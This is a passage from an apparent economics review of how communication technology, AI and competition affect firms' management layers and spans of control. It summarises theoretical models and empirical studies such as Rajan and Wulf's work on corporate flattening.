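The effects are also fairly small. Bloom and colleagues calculate what would happen if the use of each technology rose by 60%, roughly the gap in computing capital per hour worked between Europe and the United States at the time. ERP would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations, intranets would lower it by about as much, and CAD/CAM would widen spans by 0.4%. The researchers regard the ERP effect as substantial because matching it would take a 38% rise in the proportion of graduates. But that comparison may mostly show that the proportion of graduates also has little effect on autonomy.

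Firms choose their own technology, so a firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. To better isolate the effect of technology, the researchers used differences in telecommunication prices between countries, which depend a lot on regulation. High prices should discourage firms from using intranets most in industries that rely on them heavily. In those industries, as expected, plants in countries with high prices, such as Poland, had fewer intranets and more independent managers than plants in countries with low prices, such as Sweden.

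For ERP, they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less autonomy.

Both methods support the direction of the effects, but not their size. The estimated effect of an intranet becomes about 15 times as large as in the simple comparison, and its standard error is more than half the estimate. The ERP estimate becomes about ten times as large and comes from only 161 firms. The researchers say that prices and distance predict the use of these technologies less strongly than they would like.

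The study doesn't measure the number of layers, so it can't test the prediction that firms lose layers when workers can find answers more easily and add layers when workers can ask for help more easily. It also doesn't measure what workers know or how often they ask for help. Its data on organization come from a single survey, so it mostly compares different firms instead of following the same firm before and after it adopts a technology.

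The measure of span also fits the theory only loosely. A plant with 153 employees whose manager has seven direct reports must have supervisors in between, and the firm could add or remove a level of supervisors without changing the manager's span.

Some evidence on communication comes from outside computing. *Communication Costs and the Internal Organization of Multi-Plant Businesses* studies what happened in French corporate groups when high-speed rail cut the travel time between headquarters and remote plants. The remote plants specialized more in production and their support activities shrank, roughly as the theory predicts when people at a plant can more easily rely on people elsewhere.

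### Who earns more when questions get cheaper

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2005 paper, published as a journal article in 2006, is mainly about pay. In one of its examples, the helping cost falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the learning cost stays low. The span of the most able person in the economy grows from about 6 to about 110, partly because some firms add a third layer. The spread of pay nearly doubles among managers and experts but shrinks by about a quarter among everyone else. The least able person's pay rises by more than a third.

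Pay at the top rises because the best experts can use their knowledge on far more problems. Pay among workers becomes more equal because they learn less, which makes differences in ability matter less, and because they increasingly share the same bosses. When teams are small, a slightly better worker gets a noticeably better manager, which makes that worker more productive. As teams grow, workers of slightly different ability all have one of the few best managers, so their productivity differs only because of their own ability.

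In their survey, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this the "shadow of superstars", because the people who lose are good workers and those who narrowly miss becoming managers. In the 2005 example, some of them earn less in absolute terms after communication becomes easier.

By contrast, when learning gets cheaper, everyone learns more and the most able learn the most, so pay becomes more unequal at every level. In the 2005 examples with a helping cost of 0.8, cheaper learning more than triples the overall spread of pay.

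In the United States, the gap between high and middle earners has widened since the mid-1980s, while the gap between middle and low earners has narrowed slightly. The survey attributes this to better communication technology, which is a reasonable explanation. Many economists think that computers and offshoring replaced routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, and the survey presents the two explanations as compatible.

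Pay also affects whether workers learn answers or ask experts. If easier communication makes experts more valuable, their pay rises, and it becomes worth teaching workers some of the answers. The predictions that Bloom and colleagues test hold pay fixed, which is reasonable when only one firm adopts a technology. It is less reasonable when a whole economy gets email, and workers would then lose less of their knowledge than those predictions suggest.

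### Which cost a tool lowers

Whether new technology flattens a firm depends on whether it makes it easier for agents to find answers themselves or to ask specialists for help. When agents can search a library of past fixes, they escalate less, each specialist serves more of them, and the firm may eventually drop a layer. A chat channel to the specialists, or software that lets a specialist see the customer's screen, leads agents to escalate more, and the firm may find an extra layer worthwhile.

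A product's description can make it hard to tell which effect the product will have. An AI assistant that suggests a fix to the agent works like the library, while one that summarizes the case for the specialist works more like the chat channel, and many products do both. The firm's own records are a better guide. If agents start resolving more cases without help, the tool is probably making it easier for them to find answers. If each escalation takes less of a specialist's time, the tool is making it easier for agents to ask specialists for help.

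If a tool halves both costs, learning a fix costs $15 and asking costs $7.50, so agents should still learn whatever they need more than twice a year. They know as much as before and escalate as often, but each escalation takes half as long, so the firm needs half as many specialists. In the example with chat and no guides, the firm would still have three layers after halving both costs.

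## Checking, judgement and supervision as reasons to keep an upper layer

So far the specialists in the support firm have only answered agents' questions, so the firm could remove them as soon as that stopped being worth their time. Real specialists also check replies before customers see them, decide what to do when a case could be handled in several ways, and notice which agents have stopped trying.

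Suppose the larger support firm's six specialists spend 60% of their week on questions and 40% on other work. If AI takes over all the questions, 2.4 specialists' worth of work remains, so the firm still needs three specialists. The layer disappears only if technology also takes over the other work, and AI may increase some of that work.

### Checking AI's answers

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou, Chen and Xie, revised March 2026) models a firm that has to check its AI's answers. The AI sometimes gives a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, and only a person who knows that kind of problem can tell the difference. Xu and his co-authors also assume that a mistake costs the firm far more than the case is worth, so a person checks everything the AI produces.

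The effect on the firm depends on how many cases the AI can attempt, how often it is wrong, how long a check takes, and which of four jobs the firm gives it.

| | AI does the job | AI assists a person |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' job | AI resolves routine cases, and workers check its answers | AI helps workers with harder cases, and experts check the results |
| Experts' job | AI answers workers' questions, and experts check the results | AI drafts experts' replies, so each escalation takes less time |

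Many products do more than one of these. Xu and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that does the worker's job when it writes a whole block of code and assists the worker when it suggests the next few words.

The firm chooses how much its workers know, as in the model's pre-AI version, and its experts can resolve every case. Suppose an expert spends 0.4 of a round on each escalated case, and wages lead the firm, before AI, to want workers who can resolve 40% of cases. The firm then gives AI the routine cases. A worker takes 0.3 of a round to check each AI answer, and the 10% of answers that are wrong each take another 0.8 of a round to correct. A case that AI handles therefore takes an average of 0.38 of a round of a worker's time, instead of a whole round. The formulas give these numbers for every 1,000 cases.

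| Share of cases AI handles | Workers | Share of cases workers can resolve | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 40% | 240 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 876 | 46% | 217 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 690 | 58% | 168 | 4.1 |
| 70% | 566 | 71% | 117 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 442 | 90% | 38 | 11.6 |
| 97% | 399 | 100% | 0 | no experts |

As AI takes on more cases, the firm needs fewer workers and each one covers more cases. Each worker then meets any given rare problem more often, so it is worth teaching workers more, by the same rule that determines whether an agent should learn to solve a problem or escalate it. At first the number of workers falls a little faster than the number of experts, and spans narrow. Later the workers know so much that they seldom escalate, so the number of experts falls much faster than the number of workers, and spans widen. When AI handles about 97% of cases, the firm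 teaches its workers everything and employs no experts.

The single-layer firm in the last row employs 399 people who can resolve any case, up from 240 in the first row. They spend about nine-tenths of their time checking and correcting AI's answers. So the people who lose their jobs are mostly the less knowledgeable workers, even though the expert layer is the one that disappears.

Whether the firm ever reaches that row depends on how long checking takes. With these wages, the expert layer disappears only if a worker can check and correct an AI-handled case in less time than an expert takes to handle an escalation. Here the worker takes 0.38 and the expert 0.4. If AI were wrong 15% of the time, the worker would take 0.42, and the firm would keep a few experts however many cases AI could attempt.

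The other three uses of AI never remove the expert layer in this model, because each leaves checking or correcting to the experts.

AI that assists workers lets them attempt cases beyond their own knowledge, but they can't tell whether the results are right. If an expert takes 0.1 of a round to check a result, and one in ten then needs a full escalation, each such case uses 0.14 of a round of expert time instead of 0.4. Even if AI could help with every case, the firm would still need one expert for about eight workers. The firm also hires less knowledgeable workers, because AI makes up for some of what they don't know.

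Using AI to answer workers' questions raises the number of experts at first. With the same figures, this use becomes worthwhile once AI can answer questions about the easiest 27% of cases. The firm then hires workers who can resolve only 14% of cases alone, down from 40%. Experts have to check cases that workers used to resolve unaided, so the number of experts per 1,000 cases jumps from 240 to 310. That number falls as AI improves, but only to about 120 when AI can answer everything.

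When AI drafts experts' replies, experts spend less time on each escalation and can each support many more workers, but an expert who gets a bad draft has to start again. With a 10% error rate, a firm would still need one expert for every 26 workers, even if the AI drafted replies instantly.

Under Xu and colleagues' formulas, no single firm would see spans narrow at first with all four uses of AI, although they describe the early narrowing as common to all four and warn firms against cutting senior staff in anticipation of later savings. If AI does the workers' tasks, spans narrow at first only if workers could resolve less than half of cases before AI arrived, whereas if AI assists workers or experts, spans narrow at first only if workers could resolve more than half. The dip is barely visible in the table above, but in a firm where workers resolve 80% of cases and an escalation takes 0.8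 of a round, using AI to assist workers would reduce the span from about six to four before it recovered to nearly seven.

The warning makes most sense for firms that use AI to answer workers' questions, where the number of experts jumps as soon as the firm adopts it. When AI does the workers' tasks, the number of experts falls from the start, and spans narrow only because the number of workers falls faster.

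In three of the four cases, the expert layer's survival depends on the assumption that somebody checks every answer. Xu and colleagues say their predictions are sharpest in software, law and financial analysis, where an answer is clearly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive. A support firm might instead check one reply in twenty and apologise for any mistakes in the others, and the checking would then be barely enough work for one specialist.

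### Answering for AI's mistakes

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask how much checking a firm will choose to pay for. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) They expect the cost of doing any measurable task to fall towards the cost of the computing it uses, while the cost of checking the result still depends on scarce human time.

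They predict that people at the top will set goals, AI agents will do the work, and people at the other end will check the results, an arrangement they call a sandwich. Managers and coordinators in the middle will lose their jobs because software can observe most of what they do and learn to copy it. "The firm may collapse to a single Director leveraging a swarm of agents," they write.

The results are checked by "liability underwriters", experts who look for hidden errors and accept responsibility for whatever they approve. A firm whose only member is its director needs an underwriter who works elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few companies with enough capital to insure other firms' AI output. The director's firm would then have a single layer because another company employs the people who do the checking, just as a firm can lose a layer by replacing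 its specialists with an outside consultancy.

Catalini and colleagues only sketch this outcome and leave the full formal treatment to a later version. Their account of when firms pay for checking is more developed and bears directly on whether an upper layer survives.

A firm will spend only so much on checking a task, and the limit depends on how much of the damage from a mistake the firm itself has to pay for. If 2% of an AI's replies are wrong and each wrong reply costs the support firm $50 in refunds, checking a reply is worth at most $1 to the firm. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and needs 90 seconds per reply costs $1.50 per check, so the firm doesn't check. If a court makes the firm pay $500 for each wrong reply, a check is worth up to $10, so the firm has specialists check the replies.

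So a firm could drop its checkers because checking has become easy or because nobody holds it responsible for its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of easy checking, since checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Corporate strategy is at the other extreme, because it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. They expect checks to be too expensive in most fields like that, so firms will be tempted to let AI make decisions unchecked.

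Firms might also use a second AI to check the first, which works if the two make different mistakes. If the first AI is wrong 10% of the time and the checker misses one error in ten, only 1% of answers are wrong and undetected. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first AI, most of the 10% could go undetected while the firm believes it has solved the problem. Catalini and colleagues think this false confidence is likely, because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it tend to resemble each other.

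They also doubt that enough people will be able to do the checking. Experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and AI is taking over that work. The experts who remain produce training data every time they correct an AI, which makes their own skills easier to automate. A firm that wants to keep a layer of checkers may therefore find it harder to replace today's checkers as they retire, unless simulated practice can replace learning on the job. This also seems a serious problem for the single-layer firm in Xu and colleagues' model, because everyone in it has to know everything and none of them started there as a beginner.

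### Decisions that take up a manager's time

Some work reaches an upper layer because someone has to make a choice that no amount of knowledge can settle beforehand. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, gives the example of a newsroom where AI can write up minor items but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, models a manager who spends a certain share of their time on each worker. AI reduces the routine part of that share, such as collecting updates and arranging schedules, and leaves a minimum, f, for decisions that matter and that the firm can't cheaply try out first. The share of a manager's time that each worker takes is

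f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK),

where c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effective that AI is. As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the share approaches f. A manager can then serve at most 1/f workers.

Farach calculates the number of management layers as log N / log S, rounded up, where N is the number of workers and S is the span of control. With a span of 32, one person can manage 32 managers, who together can manage 1,024 workers, so a firm with 1,000 workers needs two layers of managers. His formula doesn't count the workers as a layer, so this firm has three layers in the count used here. The table uses a 40-hour week.

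| Manager's time per worker | Per week | Largest span | Layers of managers for 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 hours | 3.3 | 6 |
| 6% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 16.7 | 3 |
| 3.1% | 75 minutes | 32 | 2 |
| 1% | 24 minutes | 100 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 minutes | 1,000 | 1 |

The first two rows use values from Farach's own illustrations. The firm loses three layers as its managers' span grows from about three to 17, and one more by the time the span reaches 32. The number of layers then stays the same until one person can manage all 1,000 workers. If decisions take at least 1% of a manager's time per worker, spans never pass 100 and the firm keeps two layers of managers however good its AI gets.

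A small firm, by contrast, can get down to one manager. This is possible whenever f is no more than 1/N, so a 1% minimum allows it for firms with up to 100 workers. But even if f were zero, the formula would give at least one layer of managers for any firm with more than one worker, because Farach assumes that every worker needs a manager. His model is therefore much more relevant to how many layers a large firm has than to whether a two-layer firm becomes a single-layer one.

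Nobody has measured f. Farach says he imposes it, and that his numerical examples aren't evidence about firms. The minimum might also be temporary. He discusses a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) that tested AI models on choices between directions in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would appear only after much more work. But extra training raised one model's accuracy on the software choices by nearly 18 percentage points, so the benchmark doesn't show that AI will remain unable to make this kind of judgement well.

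The cap on spans also depends on the number of decisions growing in proportion to the number of workers. If a manager spent a fixed 20% of the week on big decisions whatever the team's size, the span would still grow without limit as the time needed per worker fell. Each agent who handles difficult customers probably does add decisions, but a team that works on a single product may need the same few decisions whether it has ten members or fifty.

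Some decisions also stop needing judgement when testing the options becomes cheap. A support firm choosing between two wordings of a refund policy can have AI write both, send each to half its customers for a week and keep the better one. Farach leaves such choices out of the minimum, which covers only decisions that are hard to reverse or too slow or expensive to test.

A director who runs a firm alone with AI agents may face the same limit. If each agent raises decisions that take 1% of the director's time, the director can run at most 100 agents. To grow further, the firm would have to hire a second director or someone to manage the agents. Farach mentions the parallel but says it needs to be tested separately.

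### A theorem about fewer layers

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion from Farach's. They prove that the cheapest number of management layers is the same or smaller when AI is available, under three conditions:

- The cost of human managers rises steeply as a firm adds layers. In their formula, with a cost parameter of 0.1, the top manager costs 1.44 times as much as a front-line worker in a firm with two layers of managers, and 3.84 times as much in a firm with four.
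- AI can do at least some managers' jobs for no more than people cost, after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation.
- Starting from any number of layers above the number that is cheapest with people alone, the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, given that it has AI.

The result depends on the last condition. If removing a layer never raises costs when a firm has more than a certain number of layers, the firm has no reason to exceed that number, whatever human managers cost. The authors acknowledge that they assume this condition and that it doesn't follow from AI being cheaper than people. To prove that the firm ends up with strictly fewer layers, they have to assume that removing one more would save money.

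The theorem is correct, but it leaves open whether a firm can remove a layer without loss. Farach's minimum is one reason it might not be able to, because one person can't manage 1,000 workers who each take up at least 1% of a manager's time. Banerjee and colleagues put no limit on a manager's time, and their model leaves out how workers pass difficult problems upwards.

They do offer a reason why AI might threaten middle managers more than others. Replacing a senior manager saves more money, but firms are more reluctant to let AI make senior decisions because of accountability and reputational risk. If savings rise with seniority and reluctance rises faster near the top, the pressure to replace people is greatest somewhere in the middle. This too depends on an assumption about how savings and reluctance vary between layers, and the authors don't estimate either.

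### Watching people work

Many economists thought of managers as supervisors before they thought of them as people who answer questions. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that firm size is limited because each layer carries out only part of what the layer above it intends, and these losses multiply from layer to layer.

If each layer delivers 90% of what its superiors want, a firm with three layers of managers gets 73% of the effort it is aiming for, and one with five gets 59%. Suppose labour, including the managers, costs 70% of what fully effective workers would produce. The firm can then cover its costs with three layers but not with four. If better monitoring raises the share that each layer delivers to 95%, the firm can cover its costs with up to six layers.

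Cheaper supervision therefore leads to taller firms in this theory. Williamson took the span of control as given, so a firm could grow only by adding layers, and anything that reduced the loss at each layer made more growth worthwhile. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) later extended his model in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, using a simulation in which the quality of communication between layers changes over time. They conjectured that every hierarchy eventually loses control permanently.

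Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that whether losses across layers limit a firm's size depends on how supervisors check on employees. If employees know when a supervisor is watching, they can choose to work only at those times, and the losses may limit the firm's size, as Williamson thought. If they can't tell when they are being watched, the number of layers doesn't limit the firm's size.

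An unpredictable check can keep people working all the time if they have enough to lose. Suppose effort costs an agent the equivalent of $5 an hour, and a supervisor with 20 agents can check two of them in an hour, chosen at random. Each agent then has a 10% chance of being checked, and will keep working if getting caught slacking costs at least $50, for example through the loss of a well-paid job. If software lets the supervisor check ten agents an hour, the chance rises to 50% and the penalty only needs to be $10. Alternatively, the firm can keep the penalty at $50 and give the supervisor 100 agents.

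In this example, cheap monitoring lets each supervisor oversee more people, which can remove a layer of supervisors in a firm of a given size. Software can also make checks more likely without understanding the work very well, since it only has to notice whether people are doing it. AI that listens to every call could probably help more with supervision than with the difficult questions that specialists answer.

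But the size of the firm may change. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined these models and let the firm choose its number of layers, spans of control, wages and effort levels. In the optimal arrangement, people lower in the firm work less hard and earn less. If the firm grows without any improvement in technology, its workers put in less effort and earn less, while its top managers work harder and earn more. Better technology can ease the strain that growth puts on the hierarchy.

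Meagher extended this line of work in *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy* by letting the size of the hierarchy change as management technology improves. He found that better information technology produces larger hierarchies, and argued that this fits the history of the modern corporation. So a tool that lets a support firm of 120 agents do without a layer of supervisors might also make a firm of 1,200 agents worth building, and that larger firm might need the layer.

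### Passing information upwards

Managers also collect information from below, condense it and pass it up. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm as a group of people who add up numbers. One person who adds 40 numbers, at one number per step, needs 40 steps. Four people who add ten numbers each at the same time finish in ten steps, and a fifth needs four more to add their totals. The second layer exists to save time, in this case by cutting 40 steps to 14.

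If a computer makes adding ten times as fast, the time one person needs falls from 40 steps to the equivalent of four. That is faster than five people without a computer, so the second layer has nothing left to do. For a fixed amount of information and a fixed deadline, faster processing removes layers. But a firm with faster computers may also decide to collect more numbers, and ten times as many would bring one person's time back to 40 steps.

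*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) added the benefit of specializing. People who handle the same kind of information repeatedly get quicker at it, but a colleague then has to spend time reading what they send. When messages take a lot of time, the firm does better with fewer people in the chain, which makes hierarchies with many layers less attractive, as Ewens and Giroud note. Faster communication should therefore favour more layers and faster processing should favour fewer, much as chat systems and searchable guides had opposite effects in the model of questions and answers.

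An AI that reads 200 call summaries and writes a one-page report replaces the person who used to condense the summaries, and it makes the report quicker for the head of support to read. The first effect probably matters more here, because a team leader whose main job was writing such reports has lost that job. The few minutes the head of support gains are a weak reason to appoint more team leaders.

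The revelation principle, a basic result in the economics of incentives, implies that if communicating and processing information cost nothing, a firm would need no managers between the owner and the workers. Every employee could report everything they know to the owner, who would work out what each of them should do and send back instructions. With the right pay scheme, this would do at least as well as any hierarchy. No firm is close to this limit, but AI that can read everything an organization writes lowers both costs for firms of any size.

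According to Ewens and Giroud, theories of hierarchy commonly predict that firms need fewer layers when information processing and learning become easier. That is right for Radner's model at a given size, and usually right for knowledge hierarchies. It doesn't carry over to theories of supervision, where Meagher finds the opposite, so a study that finds fewer layers after a firm buys new technology can't by itself show that managers were there to answer questions.

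Promotion is another reason for firms to have layers, and it has little to do with information. If employees work hard in the hope of moving up, the firm needs higher jobs to promote them to. Ewens and Giroud find that companies with more layers keep their employees longer and fill more jobs by promoting from within. That fits the idea, though a company may have many layers and long-serving, internally promoted staff simply because it is old and stable. This reason for layers would remain even if AI answered every question and checked every reply. A support firm that removed its specialist jobs would have to offer its best agents something else, perhaps bonuses for the cases they resolve, if its software measured their work well enough to base pay on it.

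## Computers and the corporate hierarchy from 1958 to 2014

Soon after companies began buying computers, people started predicting that the machines would thin out middle management. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in Harvard Business Review, the article that introduced the term "information technology". The term covered fast computing, mathematical methods of making decisions, and programs that might one day imitate higher-level thinking. Middle managers spent much of their time gathering information and coordinating the people below them. Leavitt and Whisler expected the new technology to take over that work, so companies would need fewer middle managers. They also expected top executives to take back decisions they had delegated, since better information would let them plan for the whole company.

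Thirty years later the management writer Peter Drucker made a similar forecast in *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988). He expected that within 20 years the typical large company would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. He thought that whole layers of managers neither made decisions nor led anyone, and only passed information along. One of his models was the symphony orchestra, where a few hundred musicians can play directly under one conductor. Another was the British administration of India, which had no middle management even though it relied on quill pens to handle information.

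Both forecasts predicted the loss of middle managers but differed on who would then make the decisions. Leavitt and Whisler thought top management would decide more, while Drucker thought specialists would largely direct themselves.

In an earlier essay, *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalled that experts in the 1950s had predicted the end of middle management by 1980. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote. Middle management began to boom while the experts were still publicizing their prediction, and the boom lasted 20 years.

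### Where the layers came from

The standard history is Alfred Chandler's. Before the 1850s, owners ran most American businesses themselves. Railways were among the first companies to need many salaried managers, because nobody could personally supervise trains and crews spread over hundreds of miles. Manufacturers that began to produce and sell nationally needed them too, and grouped them into departments such as production, sales and finance, a structure economists call the U-form. As companies such as Du Pont and General Motors moved into more products, their department heads couldn't keep up with all of them, so in the 1920s the companies set up divisions. Each division had a general manager responsible for its profits, and a head office above them set strategy and allocated money. This arrangement, the M-form, largely replaced the U-form among big US companies. Many of them later grouped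 their divisions under group executives, and often put a chief operating officer between those executives and the chief executive. So when computers arrived, large companies were still adding layers for reasons that had little to do with computing.

### What changed at the top of large US companies

By the 1990s the business press often reported that companies were cutting management layers, but hardly anyone had measured the change across many firms. Rajan and Wulf had unusually good data from Hewitt Associates, a consulting firm that surveyed executive pay each year and asked who each manager reported to so it could match jobs across companies. The data cover more than 300 companies, with an average of 47,500 employees, from 1986 to 1998. The table gives averages for the 51 companies that appear in every year.

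| | 1986 | 1993 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers reporting directly to the chief executive | 4.4 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Positions between the chief executive and a division head | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Share of division heads who report directly to the chief executive | 5% | 22% | 31% |
| Chief operating officers per company | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Employees per company | 86,000 | 82,000 | 74,000 |

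The median number of direct reports rose from four to seven, so a few companies with very wide spans don't explain the trend. Growth doesn't explain it either, since the companies shrank. The increase is the same without the companies that made large acquisitions. In the full sample, whose membership changes from year to year, the average number of direct reports rose from 4.5 to 6.8.

The number of positions between the chief executive and the division heads fell by about 25%, or 0.4 of a position on average, as if two companies in five had each removed one. To check that this wasn't just because companies had merged small divisions into bigger ones with more important heads, Rajan and Wulf followed about 2,400 division-head jobs over time. By 1998 the same job was about 0.3 of a position closer to the top than in 1986, after allowing for changes in the division's size.

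Nearly all the fall in the number of intermediate positions came by 1993, while about 70% of the increase in chief executives' direct reports came afterwards. With only 51 companies, the figures vary a lot from year to year, but the timing suggests that chief executives didn't gain direct reports simply because the managers in between had left.

The jobs of the new direct reports are further evidence of this. Group and division heads account for about 1.5 of the increase, and heads of functions such as finance, law, human resources and public relations for about another 1.4. Most of the function heads didn't run businesses, and many had previously reported to someone else at head office.

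Some of the removed positions were chief operating officer jobs. Rajan and Wulf estimate that having a chief operating officer reduces the number of managers who report directly to the chief executive by about two. Comparing estimates with and without them, the loss of chief operating officer and chief administrative officer jobs explains about a quarter of the fall in intermediate positions within companies. Because a chief operating officer is a layer of one person, removing the job is delayering in the strict sense but gets rid of very few managers.

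The survey counted levels only down to the division heads, who each had an average of 4,700 people below them in 1998. If every manager in such a division had ten direct reports, the division would need about four layers of managers, including its head. Most of the middle managers Leavitt, Whisler and Drucker wrote about therefore worked in the part of the company that the survey left out. Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom had full personnel records for one firm, covering every level, and reported in 1994 that its number of levels stayed constant over time.

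### Computers or competition

Rajan and Wulf list three possible causes. Tougher competition may have required quicker decisions, and each layer that has to approve a decision delays it. Investors may have forced executives to get rid of managers the executives had hired to build empires. Or information technology may have let top managers supervise more subordinates.

Rajan and Wulf found little support for the second explanation. Companies with more institutional shareholders, or with stronger shareholder rights, had no fewer positions between the chief executive and the division heads. Companies with fewer of these positions did not have higher market values. They point out that investors could still have caused the change. If the threat of a takeover made every company adjust in good time, the data would show no relationship.

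They left competition and computers for later work, though Wulf told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that she found competition the most convincing cause. This is hard to test because a company's structure may affect how much competition it faces, for instance by making it slow to respond to rivals.

Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, avoided this problem by studying a trade agreement. The United States and Canada agreed to abolish all tariffs between them from January 1989. The agreement was in doubt until a close Canadian election a few weeks earlier, so US companies had little reason to reorganize in advance. Companies in industries with high tariffs on Canadian goods suddenly faced more competition, while those in industries with no tariffs faced about the same competition as before. If competition flattens companies,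 the first group should have flattened more after 1989.

The study used the same Hewitt survey, extended to 1999 and limited to 230 manufacturers with 1,524 divisions. It measured the extra competition by the industry's average tariff in 1986–88, before the agreement. It compared each division or company only with itself over time and allowed each its own trend.

For a company in an industry with an average tariff, about 4%, they estimate that the agreement

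- removed 0.146 of a position between the chief executive and a division head, or about 11%, and
- added 0.32 of a direct report to the chief executive, or about 6%.

The average company in the sample lost around half a position and gained two and a half direct reports over the period. The agreement therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the fall in positions and 13% of the rise in direct reports at an average company. The estimate for positions is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.24.

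For example, in 1988 one textile manufacturer, in an industry with a tariff of 8.8%, had five managers reporting to its chief executive and two positions between the chief executive and each division head. By 1991 it no longer had a chief operating officer, seven managers reported to the chief executive, and only one position separated the chief executive from each division head.

Several checks support the result. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the agreement had begun in 1988, they found no effect, so the companies hadn't started to flatten early. Canada's tariff cuts on US goods, which gave US companies a chance to expand, had no significant effect on their structure. Changes of chief executive flattened companies by about 0.18 of a position, but allowing for them didn't change the effect of the agreement.

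The researchers also tested computers directly, using each industry's annual investment in information technology. Total investment had no significant relationship with either measure. Investment in communication technology was significantly associated with more positions between the chief executive and the division heads, as Garicano's theory predicts when it becomes easier to send questions. However, the researchers say the data, which cover very broad industries, are much too aggregated for a conclusive analysis. The evidence against a large flattening effect from computers is therefore weaker than the tariff evidence for an effect of competition.

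It is less clear why competition flattens companies. Simple cost-cutting doesn't explain this well, because an average tariff cut raised division heads' total pay by about 7%, and the remaining group managers also earned more. The share of division heads' pay that came from long-term incentives rose by 3.5 percentage points. Guadalupe and Wulf think this suggests that division heads were making more of the decisions, since companies tend to tie pay more closely to results when they give a manager more freedom. Companies also narrowed their range of businesses, which may have made some intermediate positions unnecessary.

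### Functional managers at the top

*Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012) looks more closely at the jobs of the people who report to the chief executive, adding organization charts from 43 companies in 2004–2008 to the Hewitt data. The average number of direct reports rose from about five in the late 1980s to about ten. The average number of general managers, who run businesses, rose from 1.6 to 2.9. Functional managers, who run one activity such as finance or marketing for the whole company, rose from 3.1 to 6.7, nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

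IBM is the researchers' example. When Lou Gerstner became chief executive in 1993, the heads of IBM's businesses were largely independent of each other, and each business did its own marketing. The company was running about 100 campaigns through various agencies. Gerstner created the job of chief marketing officer, and the new officer moved the work to a single agency. By 1994 Gerstner had 14 direct reports, nine of them functional managers.

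To test whether computers were related to the change, the researchers counted personal computers per employee at each company between 1986 and 1999. They related changes in that number, and in how diversified the company's businesses were, to changes in its top team. They separated functions that depend on knowing particular products, such as marketing and research, from administrative ones, such as finance, law and human resources.

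| | General managers | Product functions | Administrative functions | All direct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computers per employee | no clear change | no clear change | more | no clear change |
| More diversified businesses | more | fewer | no clear change | more |

The last column fits poorly with the idea that computers let a chief executive manage more people. Companies that bought more computers changed who reported to the chief executive without increasing the number of direct reports. The effect of computers is small, about 0.12 of an administrative manager for a typical difference in computers per employee. The effect is larger, 0.41, for the number of devices on the company's local networks, which better measures how easily people can communicate.

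The researchers' explanation is that financial and personnel data look much the same in every business, so once computers make the data easy to send, head office can manage finance or personnel for the whole company. Information about different products is harder to combine, so head office takes over marketing or research mainly when the company's businesses are similar.

This fits the theory's prediction that cheap communication moves decisions upwards, but the evidence is weaker than for the trade agreement. A company planning to centralize its finances might buy a computer network to do so, and the researchers don't claim to have found the effect of computers alone. For some functions, they also can't tell whether the company created a new job or moved an existing one up. The results hold when they compare each company only with itself. They also aren't simply due to newly appointed heads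 of information technology, since companies with more computers were no more likely to have one reporting to the chief executive.

### Flat doesn't mean decentralized

Rajan and Wulf originally saw signs of delegation in the flattening. Division heads who moved closer to the chief executive earned more, had more long-term incentives, and seemed more likely to become officers of the company. The evidence on officers was thin, since the chance that a division head was an officer rose by about five percentage points and most of the estimates for individual years are not statistically significant.

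Guadalupe and colleagues found that division heads who begin to report directly to the chief executive earn about 13% more in total. But each additional head of a product function who joins the top team is associated with a 5.4% fall in division heads' pay, so two such appointments would cancel most of the gain. Extra administrative managers make no difference to division heads' pay. This suggests that a chief marketing officer, unlike a chief financial officer, takes over some of the division heads' work.

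By 2012 Wulf had changed her interpretation. The economist Peter Klein's *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy* (2013) quotes her article from that year, in which she wrote that flattening had occurred "but it is not what it is widely assumed to be". Companies had removed layers and widened spans, but those that did so made more decisions at the top. Chief executives told her in interviews that they had flattened their companies to get closer to the businesses. Their diaries showed that the chief executives of flattened companies spent more time in internal meetings and conversations.

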